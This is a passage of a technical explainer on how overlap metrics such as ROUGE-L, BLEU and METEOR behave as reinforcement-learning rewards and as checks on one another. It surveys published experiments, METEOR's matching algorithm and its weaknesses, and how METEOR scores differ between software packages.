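ROUGE can also miss an improvement. On Reddit posts, the models trained on human feedback scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models. But people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. The earlier study *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* also trained summarisers on a reward learned from human ratings, and people rated their summaries significantly higher than those of the best existing systems.

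### Does the content of the reward matter?

A score can rise after reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) trained a German–English translation model with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When the training was repeated with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

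A constant reward can change a model because plain REINFORCE, without a baseline, raises the probability of whatever the model samples. In principle these changes cancel out on average, but training draws only a few samples in each context, and most of them are words that were already likely. Those words keep gaining probability because the samples that would reverse the trend are rare. The model's output distribution becomes more concentrated on them, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. They suspect that this effect, rather than the content of the reward, produced much of the BLEU gain.

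This can't explain the ROUGE gain Paulus and colleagues found. They used the self-critical loss, which produces no update when the reward is constant. The fragments also fit the specific rule the model was trained on. But the experiment shows why a supervised baseline alone isn't a sufficient control. If an uninformative reward produces the same gain, the gain isn't evidence that the model learned from the metric.

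Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, challenged the more general conclusion. On the kind of text their model had already been trained on, a constant reward added at most 0.04 BLEU, while informative rewards added up to about 1 point. The difference was larger when they adapted a model to a new kind of text. A constant reward left the starting score of 20.35 unchanged, while the best method with a BLEU reward raised it to 27.08. They conclude that the reward matters when the model has something to learn from it.

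Both studies measured success only in BLEU, so neither shows that the translations got better. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) cites an earlier result from Wu and colleagues, who reported in 2016 that reinforcement learning had raised BLEU but that human evaluation did not reflect the gain.

### BLEUBERI

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) returned to BLEU as a reward, using it to train modern language models on a much broader task, following users' instructions. They first checked how well BLEU predicts human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. With five references written by strong language models, BLEU matched human preferences 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1 percent for choosing the longer answer. This is better than most earlier work would suggest. *Semantically-Aware Rewards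 for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), for example, describes overlap metrics as poorly correlated with human preferences on long outputs.

Chang and colleagues then used GRPO to train three models on 5,000 prompts, chosen because the starting models' answers to them had low BLEU scores. They compared the BLEU reward with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, with supervised training on the same prompts and, for two of the models, with a random reward between 0 and 1. The random reward is a suitable control because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward would produce no update, while random rewards still do.

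The evaluation used four sets of test questions: MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded the answers. The table gives the average over the four tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Supervised | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
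| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The random reward raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four, while the BLEU reward improved both, so the gains depended on what BLEU measured. The reported metric was not the training reward, so the gains are also not circular in the way that BLEU gains would be. The grader could still reward some of the same features as BLEU, because language models wrote many of the references and a grader that is also a language model may score answers in that style higher.

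The human comparison only partly addresses this concern. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, each with one answer from Qwen2.5-7B trained on BLEU and one from the version trained with the reward model. The first annotator judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of pairs, and the second in 52.5 percent. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so two equally good models would score above 50 percent, and the second annotator may have slightly preferred the other model. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, although they hadn't seen any outputs beforehand and didn't know which model had written which answer. The result supports the claim that the two rewards led to answers of similar quality, but it doesn't directly show that people preferred the trained model to the starting one, because the annotators didn't compare those two.

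### Why BLEUBERI came out differently

The starting models are one likely reason. Paulus and colleagues trained a small network on a few hundred thousand summaries, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had already learned from vast amounts of text. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model samples, and a fluent model rarely samples a sentence cut off at "has". Llama could not yet handle chat-style prompts well enough to be a starting point, so Chang and colleagues first gave it a round of supervised training.

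*Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that people preferred the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article to the reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Part of that gap came from length, but the references were also flawed. The researchers examined 20 cases in which people strongly preferred the article's opening. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. A model that imitates such references more closely doesn't necessarily write better summaries.

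Chang and colleagues found that BLEU's agreement with human preferences depended on the quality of the reference. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU agreed with human preferences more than 72 percent of the time. With one from a very small Qwen model, agreement fell to 60.9 percent, lower than for always choosing the longer answer. But references that gave better agreement didn't reliably produce better models when used for training, and the correlation between agreement and model quality was only 0.34.

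Fragments raise a BLEU score less than a ROUGE-L score, because isolated matches such as "in" and "and" add little to a score based on runs of up to four words. Chang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L agreed with human preferences on existing answers about as well as BLEU did, and that training with a reward combining BLEU and ROUGE worked about as well as training with BLEU. Neither result shows what would happen if a modern model were trained on ROUGE-L alone.

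Limits on drift from the starting model may have helped as well. One common limit is a penalty on the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the score from the reward model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An output loses reward if the new model gives it a much higher probability than the starting model did. This makes it costly to adopt a habit that the starting model would have found very unlikely. The supervised term in a mixed loss has a similar effect.

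A short training run also limits drift. Chang and colleagues made one pass through their 5,000 prompts, in 1,250 batches of four. Their models still picked up at least one habit that would not obviously raise BLEU scores. The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27.1 percent (7B) and 51.6 percent (3B) of their answers with "Certainly!", a word that appears in fewer than 1 percent of the references. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight tendency already present in Qwen, and they removed such openings before the human comparison.

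## How METEOR matches stems, synonyms and paraphrases

METEOR (Metric for Evaluation of Translation with Explicit ORdering) first appeared in 2004, the same year as ROUGE-L, as an alternative to BLEU. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) objected that BLEU does not measure recall, that it measures word order only indirectly through longer runs of matching words, and that it can give a single sentence a score of zero for lacking one such run. METEOR instead pairs individual words in the output with words in the reference, and can pair words that are spelled differently.

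### The 2005 algorithm

METEOR builds the pairing, called an alignment, in three stages. It first pairs identical words. From the words left over, it pairs those that the Porter stemmer reduces to the same stem. It then pairs any remaining words that share a set of synonyms in WordNet, a database of English words. Each word can belong to only one pair, so repeating a word from the reference doesn't add to an output's credit.

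A stage can often pair the words in several ways. METEOR takes the alignment with the most pairs and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest crossings. Two pairs cross if the lines joining their words would cross when the output is written above the reference. For example, the reference about the doctor and the paraphrase both contain "the" twice. METEOR pairs the first "the" with the first and the second with the second, because the lines would cross if they were swapped.

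Precision $P$ and recall $R$ work as in ROUGE-L, except that a word counts as matched when it has a partner. METEOR combines them as

$$F_{mean} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P},$$

a harmonic mean that gives recall nine times the weight of precision.

To judge word order, METEOR groups the pairs into chunks. A chunk is a run of pairs whose words are next to each other, in the same order, in both texts. More chunks for the same number of matches mean a more scrambled output, and the score falls accordingly:

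$$\text{penalty} = 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3, \qquad \text{score} = F_{mean}\,(1-\text{penalty}).$$

The penalty reaches its maximum of one half when no two matched words are neighbours in both texts. It never reaches zero, so even an exact copy of a six-word reference scores 0.998. With several references, METEOR uses the one that gives the highest score.

### Scores for the running example

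Candidate A, "the physician examined the ill patient", gains from each stage.

| Stages used | New pairs | Matches | Chunks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | the, examined, the | 3 | 2 | 0.426 |
| Exact, stem | patient–patients | 4 | 3 | 0.526 |
| Exact, stem, synonym | physician–doctor, ill–sick | 6 | 1 | 0.998 |

The synonyms add two matches and fill the gaps between the other matches, which reduces three chunks to one. As a result, A now scores as high as an exact copy.

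Candidate B, the contradiction with "never", has six matches in two chunks. Its precision is 6/7 and its recall is 1, so $F_{mean}$ is 0.984. The penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³ = 0.019, and the score is 0.965. METEOR corrects ROUGE-L's low score for the paraphrase, A, and ranks it above B, but scores the contradiction almost as high. More examples show that this ranking is fragile.

| Output | ROUGE-L F1 | METEOR (2005) |
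|---|---|---|
| *Reference: "the doctor examined the sick patients"* | | |
| A: "the physician examined the ill patient" | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| B: "the doctor never examined the sick patients" | 0.92 | 0.965 |
| "the doctor carefully examined the sick patients" | 0.92 | 0.965 |
| "the clinician examined the ill patient" | 0.50 | 0.807 |
| *Reference: "police killed the gunman"* | | |
| "police kill the gunman" | 0.75 | 0.992 |
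| "the gunman police killed" | 0.50 | 0.938 |
| "the gunman kill police" | 0.50 | 0.789 |

B scores 0.03 lower because it contains an extra word, and the harmless "carefully" lowers the score as much as "never". WordNet doesn't list "clinician" as a synonym of "doctor", so a paraphrase that uses it scores well below the contradiction. METEOR distinguishes word order more finely than ROUGE-L, which gives the last two outputs the same score, but a sentence in which the gunman kills the police still gets a METEOR score of 0.789.

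### Where flexible matching goes wrong

Banerjee and Lavie call their synonym stage "a poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm" because it ignores which sense of a word the text uses. Two words match if any sense of one shares a synonym set with any sense of the other. For example, WordNet lists "sick" and "cat" together as verbs meaning to vomit, so METEOR can match the adjective "sick" with the noun "cat".

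Stemming has a similar drawback. "Examined" and "examination" have the same Porter stem, so the ungrammatical "the doctor examination the sick patients" also scores 0.998. *DEMETR* (2022) tested metrics by damaging translations in controlled ways and checking whether the score fell. When the damage changed a word's part of speech, METEOR scored the damaged translation lower in 29.3 percent of cases, compared with 63.3 percent for BLEU. Stem matching is the likely cause, since it can give the damaged sentence the same score as the original.

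Mistakes like candidate B occur in real translations. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, describe an Arabic tweet whose correct translation ends "may God not forgive you". Twitter's translation left out "not", but METEOR still scored it 0.91, compared with 0.99 for the correct version. Saadany and Orăsan attribute the high score to the low weight that later versions of METEOR give to common words such as "not". However, the 2005 formula, which has no such weights, gives 0.92 because the output is missing only one word in twelve.

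They also edited 100 restaurant reviews, changing one word in a way that either reversed the sentiment or didn't. The average scores for the two kinds of edit differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on METEOR, BLEU and BERTScore. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) found a related problem when metrics rank whole translation systems. For many language pairs, the metrics' rankings agreed less with human rankings on sentences that contained negation, although METEOR did better than BLEU.

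### Meteor 1.5

Matching single words can't recognise a phrase that has been reworded as a whole. METEOR 1.5, described in *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014), therefore includes a fourth kind of match, between phrases listed in a paraphrase table. Earlier versions already had such tables for English and several other languages, and the 2014 paper shows how to build one automatically for any language with enough translated text.

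The method goes through another language. If translators render both "is in charge of" and "runs" as the French "dirige", the two English phrases are probably paraphrases. For an English phrase $e_1$, the probability that $e_2$ is a paraphrase is

$$P(e_2 \mid e_1) = \sum_f P(f \mid e_1)\,P(e_2 \mid f),$$

where $f$ runs over the foreign phrases that can translate $e_1$. Suppose "is in charge of" becomes "dirige" 30 percent of the time, and "dirige" becomes "runs" 20 percent of the time. This route then contributes 0.06. Denkowski and Lavie discard paraphrases with a total probability below 0.01. They also discard any $e_2$ that is merely a part of $e_1$, so that leaving out words doesn't count as paraphrasing.

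Version 1.5 no longer gives every match full credit. For English, an exact match counts 1.00, a synonym 0.80, and a stem or a paraphrase 0.60. It also gives content words three times the weight of function words, which are the very common words such as "the" and "of". The formulas keep their form but have adjustable parameters:

$$F_{mean} = \frac{PR}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha)R}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \gamma\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{\beta}.$$

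The 2005 version corresponds to $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Lavie and Agarwal (2007) began fitting these values to human judgments. By version 1.5, the English settings were $\alpha = 0.85$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.6$.

Partial credit weakens METEOR's preference for the correct paraphrase. If "the" is the only function word in the example, the words of A have a total weight of 3.5. A's matches receive credit for 2.9 of this, so precision, recall and $F_{mean}$ are all 0.83. B matches every word of the reference exactly, and its $F_{mean}$ is 0.97 if "never" counts as a content word. Before the word-order penalty, which lowers B's score more, the contradiction scores higher than the paraphrase, as it did under ROUGE-L.

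Version 1.5 also changed the alignment rule. Among alignments that cover equally many words, it picks the one with the fewest chunks, whereas the 2005 version picked the one with the fewest crossings. For example, suppose the output is "on the mat sat the cat" and the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". The alignment with the fewest crossings pairs the first "the" in the output with the first in the reference, and the second with the second. This breaks up "on the mat" and "the cat" and leaves six chunks, for a score of 0.5. The newer rule keeps both phrases whole and finds three chunks, which would score 0.94 under the 2005 penalty.

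### How well METEOR tracks human judgment

Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on Arabic-to-English and Chinese-to-English translations from a 2003 evaluation. Two judges had graded each translation for adequacy and fluency, and every sentence had four reference translations. For the Chinese data, they compared each system's METEOR score with its average human grade. They also correlated the scores of individual translations with their human grades within each system, then averaged the correlations across systems.

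| Measure | Between systems, Chinese | Within systems, Arabic | Within systems, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.817 | not tested | not tested |
| Precision only | 0.752 | 0.287 | 0.286 |
| Recall only | 0.941 | 0.334 | 0.320 |
| $F_{mean}$ | 0.952 | 0.340 | 0.327 |
| METEOR | 0.964 | 0.347 | 0.331 |

METEOR's system-level correlation of 0.964 is impressive, but it is based on only seven systems. The standard 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.77 to 0.99 for METEOR, and 0.17 to 0.97 for BLEU's correlation of 0.817. The table suggests that much of METEOR's lead over BLEU comes from recall, since recall alone reaches 0.941.

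The figures for individual translations are much lower. A correlation of 0.347 means METEOR accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the human grades. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the judges, and adjusting the grades for this raises the correlations to 0.403 and 0.365. Correlations for individual translations matter more for reinforcement learning, which compares individual outputs, but these were calculated across translations of different sentences, not rival translations of the same one.

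Banerjee and Lavie also added the matching stages one at a time. With exact matches only, METEOR's correlations with human judgments were 0.312 for Arabic and 0.293 for Chinese. Adding Porter stemming raised them to 0.329 and 0.318, and adding synonyms raised them to 0.347 and 0.331. Together, stemming and synonyms added less than 0.04 for each language.

In later tests, METEOR has at best a modest advantage over BLEU and ROUGE-L. Denkowski and Lavie report a Kendall's τ of 0.214 with human rankings of English translations from 2013, compared with 0.124 for BLEU. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that a metric ranks as people do minus the share it ranks the other way. Leaving ties aside, METEOR therefore agreed with people on about 61 percent of pairs and BLEU on 56 percent. *DiffScore* (2026) includes ROUGE-L in a similar comparison, on translations into English from seven languages. METEOR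 averaged 0.231, ROUGE-L 0.196 and BERTScore 0.343. METEOR scored higher than ROUGE-L on five of the seven languages.

METEOR may be no better than ROUGE-L at judging whether an answer is factually correct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) used each metric to sort 900 answers into correct and incorrect, choosing the cut-off that best fitted human labels. Agreement with those labels beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.405 for METEOR and 0.433 for ROUGE-L.

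### What METEOR shares with ROUGE-L

| | ROUGE-L | METEOR (2005) | Meteor 1.5, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the output with | The reference | The reference | The reference |
| Words that can match | Identical words; stems optional | Identical words, stems, synonyms | The same, and paraphrases |
| Credit for inexact matches | Full, for stems if used | Full | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Weight of recall relative to precision | Equal in F1 | 9 times | 5.7 times |
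| Words out of order | Don't count | Count, with a penalty of up to 50% | Count, with a penalty of up to 60% |

None of the three uses the source document. They all inherit the reference's flaws and score an output higher for using the reference's words in the same order.

A sample run in Denkowski's *Meteor 1.5* manual shows how large this common core can be. METEOR matched 45,535 words in a translation system's output. Of these, 37,110 (81 percent) were exact matches, 15 percent were paraphrases, 2 percent were synonyms and 1 percent were stems. Function words made up more than half of the exact matches.

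A paper can show how much the flexible matches contribute by reporting METEOR twice, once with exact matches only and once with stems, synonyms and paraphrases included. *Get To The Point* (See et al., 2017) did this for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Its models were trained by supervised learning, without a ROUGE reward. The pointer-generator model can copy words from the article, and the coverage mechanism discourages repetition. The lead-3 baseline copies the article's first three sentences.

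| System | ROUGE-L | METEOR, exact | METEOR, full | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 28.83 | 12.03 | 13.20 | 1.17 |
| Pointer-generator | 33.42 | 15.35 | 16.65 | 1.30 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 36.38 | 17.32 | 18.72 | 1.40 |
| Lead-3 | 36.57 | 20.48 | 22.21 | 1.73 |

The difference between the two scores measures how much credit METEOR gives beyond exact word matches, not how much a model paraphrases. See and colleagues note that all their models gain more than a point from flexible matching, and suggest that the models may be doing some rewording. But Lead-3, in the last row, gains the most even though it can't reword anything. Its flexible matches arise because the people who wrote the references reworded the article. The extra credit is small here, at 1.40 of the best model's 18.72 points.

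Flexible matching also fails to credit a summary that chooses different content and wording. One of See and colleagues' references reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". They point out that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a valid summary of the same article but has a ROUGE score of zero. The 2005 version of METEOR gives it zero too. Even "smugglers" and "smuggling" don't match, because the Porter stemmer gives them different stems.

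### ROUGE with synonyms

Researchers have also tried adding flexible matching to ROUGE. *Better Summarization Evaluation with Word Embeddings for ROUGE* (2015) replaced exact matching with the similarity of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning, and found a better correlation with human judgments. *ROUGE 2.0* (2018) uses WordNet, as METEOR does, but for nouns it also accepts some broader and narrower terms.

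According to *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), none of the synonym-based and paraphrase-based variants of ROUGE caught on, and ROUGE remained the default. But *Not All Is Lost* (Chatterjee, Golhar and colleagues, 2026) still reports paraphrase-aware ROUGE variants alongside ordinary ROUGE and METEOR for personalised headlines.

### Different programs give different METEOR scores

The original METEOR program is written in Java, while most language-model research uses Python. Some Python packages call the Java program, and others reimplement the metric. The best-known reimplementation, in the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), follows the older design. Its code, by Krishna (*Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*), matches exact words, Porter stems and WordNet synonyms, and uses the 2005 parameter values. It has no paraphrase table, no partial credit and no extra weight for content words.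 The METEOR function from Hugging Face, which hosts widely used machine-learning software, calls NLTK's code.

*Meh-Tricks*, a 2024 student project by cluebbers at the University of Göttingen, measured how much this matters. It ran eight packages on the same summaries, the first three sentences of each of about 13,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles.

| Package | METEOR score |
|---|---|
| nlg-eval, SummEval | 0.221 |
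| pycocoevalcap | 0.218 |
| GenerationEval | 0.217 |
| language-evaluation | 0.167 |
| NLTK, Hugging Face | 0.382 |
| VizSeq | 0.332 |

The packages that score about 0.22 use the Java program, and their scores agree with the 22.21 (on a 100-point scale) that See and colleagues reported for the same method on the test articles. NLTK scores the same kind of summary 16 points higher on that scale. A researcher who scored a new model with NLTK and copied the baseline's score from an older paper could report a large gain even if the model were no better.

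The word-order penalty probably explains much of the gap. The sample run in the Meteor manual had 0.44 chunks per matched word. That gives a penalty of 51 percent with the version 1.5 settings, but would give only 4 percent with the 2005 settings, which NLTK uses.

NLTK also departs from the 2005 algorithm in a way that can lower a score. Its documentation says the alignment has the fewest crossings, but the code doesn't search for that alignment. It works backwards through the output and pairs each word with the last matching word still free in the reference. If the output is just "the doctor", the code pairs its "the" with the second "the" of the reference, the one before "sick patients". That makes two chunks where one was possible, and the score falls from 0.33 to 0.18. An earlier bug could raise scores because the code counted near matches such as "create" and "creates" twice, as NLTK's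 developers explain in *A request for someone to verify this fix please*. A test case in NLTK's *Sample usage for meteor* records that this could push a score above 1.

Readers usually can't tell which version of METEOR a paper used. In a collection of about 73,000 papers on language processing, cluebbers found 1,613 that contain the word "meteor", though a few may use it in the astronomical sense. Only 34 percent of the 1,613 cited a software package, and none listed METEOR's parameters. Among the papers that did cite a package, roughly 60 percent used the Java program and 40 percent used NLTK's version. The METEOR article a paper cites doesn't reliably identify the version either, because papers that use NLTK tend to cite the 2014 article even though NLTK's version follows the earlier design. A paper that uses METEOR as a check on ROUGE-L therefore needs to name the package and its version.

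## What happens to METEOR when a model is trained on ROUGE-L

Elmakies and colleagues at IBM ran the closest thing to a direct test of METEOR as a check on ROUGE-L. They trained one speech model five times, each time with a different overlap score as the reward, and scored every version on the same six metrics.

Granite Speech 2B receives a recorded audiobook passage and a written question about it, and writes an answer. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers. Reinforcement learning started from the released model, which had no training in answering questions about speech. The supervised baseline is a separate copy trained to predict the reference answers.

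| Training | BLEU | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.74 | 91.17 | 56.66 | 40.25 | 51.26 | 53.01 |
| Supervised | 40.88 | 94.15 | 65.13 | 49.07 | 61.50 | 64.64 |
| Reward: ROUGE-L | 37.95 | 93.56 | 68.68 | 53.84 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
| Reward: ROUGE-1 | 38.81 | 93.54 | 68.87 | 53.45 | 64.76 | 60.65 |
| Reward: ROUGE-2 | 37.82 | 93.52 | 68.59 | 54.15 | 65.27 | 58.87 |
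| Reward: METEOR | 37.69 | 94.04 | 66.99 | 51.74 | 62.63 | 70.25 |
| Reward: BLEU | 44.90 | 94.45 | 68.56 | 53.35 | 64.88 | 68.48 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L scores 3.94 points higher on ROUGE-L than the supervised baseline, but 5.37 points lower on METEOR and 2.93 lower on BLEU. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 also rise, so reporting more kinds of ROUGE would not have revealed these drops.

Comparing with the starting model instead leads to the opposite conclusion. ROUGE-L rises by 14.18 points and METEOR by 6.26, so the METEOR check seems to confirm the gain. Both comparisons are correct, because training on ROUGE-L did raise METEOR, but only about half as much as supervised training on the same data did.

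Training on METEOR had roughly the opposite effect. METEOR rose to 70.25, while ROUGE-L ended only 1.13 points above the supervised baseline and BLEU fell to 37.69. Only the model trained on BLEU beat the supervised baseline on all six metrics. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.56 points below that of the model trained on ROUGE-L, so most of the ROUGE-L gain was possible without lowering METEOR.

Elmakies and colleagues conclude that optimising a metric gives the best result on that metric but usually worse results on the others. They prefer BLEU as the reward because it gives the highest average over the six metrics. That average includes the metric each model was trained on, and half of the six metrics are ROUGE scores. BERTScore is better evidence for their choice because none of the models trained on it, and the BLEU-trained model scores highest on it too.

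*RewardsOfSum* (2021), a paper on rewards for summarisation, cites earlier work in which training on BERTScore did not reliably raise ROUGE, and concludes that researchers should align the reward with the evaluation metric. Following that advice here would have hidden the fall in METEOR.

### Shorter answers could explain the fall

The model trained on ROUGE-L may have scored lower on METEOR because of the length of its outputs, even if it didn't gain matching words at the expense of meaning. METEOR weights recall heavily, so it treats length differently from ROUGE-L's F1. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, F1 is 0.82 and the $F_{mean}$ of the 2005 METEOR is 0.72. If we swap precision and recall, F1 is still 0.82, but $F_{mean}$ is 0.96.

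To see how this depends on length, suppose an output of $n$ words matches $M$ words of a reference of $m$ words, and both metrics count the same matches. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{m+n}, \qquad F_{mean} = \frac{10M}{9m+n}, \qquad \frac{F_{mean}}{F_1} = \frac{5(1+k)}{9+k},$$

where $k = n/m$ is the length of the output relative to the reference. The number of matches cancels out of the ratio. At equal F1, a shorter output always has the lower $F_{mean}$.

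From the formulas, we also expect training on ROUGE-L to produce shorter answers than training on METEOR. An extra word raises the expected F1 if its chance of matching is more than half the current score, but for $F_{mean}$, the chance only has to exceed a tenth of the score. When both scores are 0.65, the thresholds are 33 percent and 6.5 percent, so a word with a 20 percent chance of matching lowers the expected F1 and raises the expected $F_{mean}$.

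ROUGE-1 is the better comparison for estimating the change in answer length because, like METEOR, it counts matching words in any order. METEOR is 0.99 times ROUGE-1 for the supervised baseline and 0.86 times ROUGE-1 for the model trained on ROUGE-L. If the supervised answers were as long as the references, answers about 32 percent shorter would account for this drop. By the same calculation, answers would be 14 percent longer with the METEOR reward and 2 percent longer with the BLEU reward. These estimates are rough because they ignore synonyms and changes in word order and treat the average scores as if they came from a single answer.

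The fall in BLEU fits this explanation too. BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score by $e^{1-m/n}$ when the outputs are shorter than the references. For outputs 32 percent shorter, the penalty removes more than a third of the score.

Even if the answers became shorter, they may not have become worse. Suppose the question is why the captain left the house, and the reference answer is "the captain left the house because his brother was ill".

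| Answer | ROUGE-L F1 | METEOR (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| "because his brother was ill" | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| "the captain left the house because his brother was ill and had asked for money" | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The short answer is complete and correct. The long one adds a claim that the reference doesn't support, yet both metrics score it higher, METEOR by a much wider margin. But a model that writes shorter answers could also leave out "because his brother was ill", and the drop in METEOR would then be justified.

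Elmakies and colleagues don't report answer length, or precision and recall separately, and nobody rated the answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the answers lost meaning or only words. BERTScore also fell by 0.59 points, but that doesn't settle the question, because the version they used, like METEOR, combines precision with recall and can fall when an answer leaves part of the reference unmatched.

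### How length affects ROUGE

Researchers adopted the F1 version of ROUGE for headlines partly to compare models that write at different lengths, but it only partly corrects for length. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) tested a trivial method that copies the first words of the input sentence as the headline. Its ROUGE F1 score peaked at about 18 words, where ROUGE-1 was 4.2 points higher than for the usual eight-word baseline. That is more than the 3.55 ROUGE-1 points by which the model trained on ROUGE-L beat the supervised baseline in the speech experiment. The paper recommends reporting average output length and comparing only models whose outputs are similar in length.

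Summaries with equal F1 scores can also differ greatly in length. In a comparison of news summarisers, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that GSum's summaries were about 40 percent longer than GLOBAL's, although the two systems had very similar ROUGE-1 scores. By the formula above, $F_{mean}$ would be about 15 percent higher for the longer summaries.

*An Enhanced MeanSum Method For Generating Hotel Multi-Review Summarizations* (2020) shows the same trade-off within one system, whose training objective included a length-control term. As the summaries grew longer, recall kept rising and precision kept falling, but the combined ROUGE score did not improve. A metric that favours recall as strongly as METEOR does could have risen.

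The best summary length also depends on the metric. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) tested language models at several output lengths. BERTScore was highest at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), ROUGE-1 at 100, and ratings from a language-model judge at 150. An automatic measure of factual consistency was much higher at 50 tokens than at the longer lengths. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation methods, argues more generally that a single number can't fully characterise a system that generates text.

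### News summarisers for which both scores rose

METEOR doesn't always fall below the supervised baseline. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) trained a summariser on CNN and Daily Mail articles, first by supervised learning and then by the self-critical method with a mixed loss. Their supervised baseline is therefore also the starting model.

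They compared ROUGE-L with two other rewards. One is ROUGE-L with more weight on words that a separate network scores as important. The other is based on entailment, with a classifier estimating how likely each summary sentence is to follow logically from the reference. To combine two rewards, they alternated between them during training.

| Training | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 36.07 | 18.27 |
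| Reward: ROUGE-L | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Reward: weighted ROUGE-L | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| Reward: entailment | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| Rewards: ROUGE-L and entailment | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| Rewards: weighted ROUGE-L and entailment | 37.10 | 20.02 |

With the ROUGE-L reward, ROUGE-L rose by 0.59 points and METEOR by 0.66. The reinforcement learning was light, with only 5,000 articles (less than 2 percent of the training data) and a very low learning rate. The ROUGE-L gain is less than a sixth of the gain over the supervised baseline in the speech experiment. A model that changes this little has less opportunity to learn patterns that raise one metric and lower the other.

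A third metric, the share of the reference's important words that appeared in the summary, rose slightly with the ROUGE-L reward, from 28.00 to 28.80 percent. It is another measure of recall.

Pasunuru and Bansal then tested three of the models, without further training, on DUC-2002, a set of 567 news documents with human-written summaries.

| Training | ROUGE-L on DUC-2002 | METEOR on DUC-2002 |
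|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 32.19 | 14.36 |
| Reward: ROUGE-L | 32.72 | 14.50 |
| Rewards: weighted ROUGE-L and entailment | 35.52 | 16.47 |

On these documents, the model trained on ROUGE-L alone kept almost all of its ROUGE-L gain, at 0.53 points, but its METEOR gain shrank to 0.14. That small METEOR gain is weak evidence that the training improved the summaries here. The model trained with two rewards gained much more on both metrics.

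The entailment reward produced the highest METEOR score on the news articles, although METEOR was not part of the reward. The summaries may have improved, but here too the higher score could be due to length. Very short sentences can get misleadingly high entailment scores, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the reward by the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference. At the same entailment score, a summary that is 20 percent longer earns a 20 percent higher reward. METEOR also favours longer summaries. With the weights of Meteor 1.5, summaries about 30 percent longer would account for the rise in METEOR at an unchanged ROUGE-1 score. The paper does not report the summary lengths needed to check this.

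Human readers judged only the model trained on weighted ROUGE-L and entailment. They compared its summaries of 100 articles with those of the earlier supervised model by See and colleagues, and preferred the new ones by 55 to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability. We therefore don't know whether the extra 0.66 METEOR points of the model trained on ROUGE-L alone reflect a difference readers would notice.

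### When METEOR rises more than the reward

*Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (Jiang and Bansal, 2018) is mainly about a change to the network. During training, Jiang and Bansal added a second decoder (the part that writes the summary) that can't look back at the article. This forces the part that reads the article to retain more of it. They trained models with and without the second decoder, first by supervised learning and then with a mixed loss that included a ROUGE-L reward. The table shows the scores before and after they introduced the reward. Some of the models use the coverage mechanism from See and colleagues.

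| Model and test set | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no coverage, CNN/Daily Mail | 33.74 → 34.00 | 16.94 → 17.55 |
| Second decoder, no coverage, CNN/Daily Mail | 34.70 → 35.03 | 18.37 → 18.86 |
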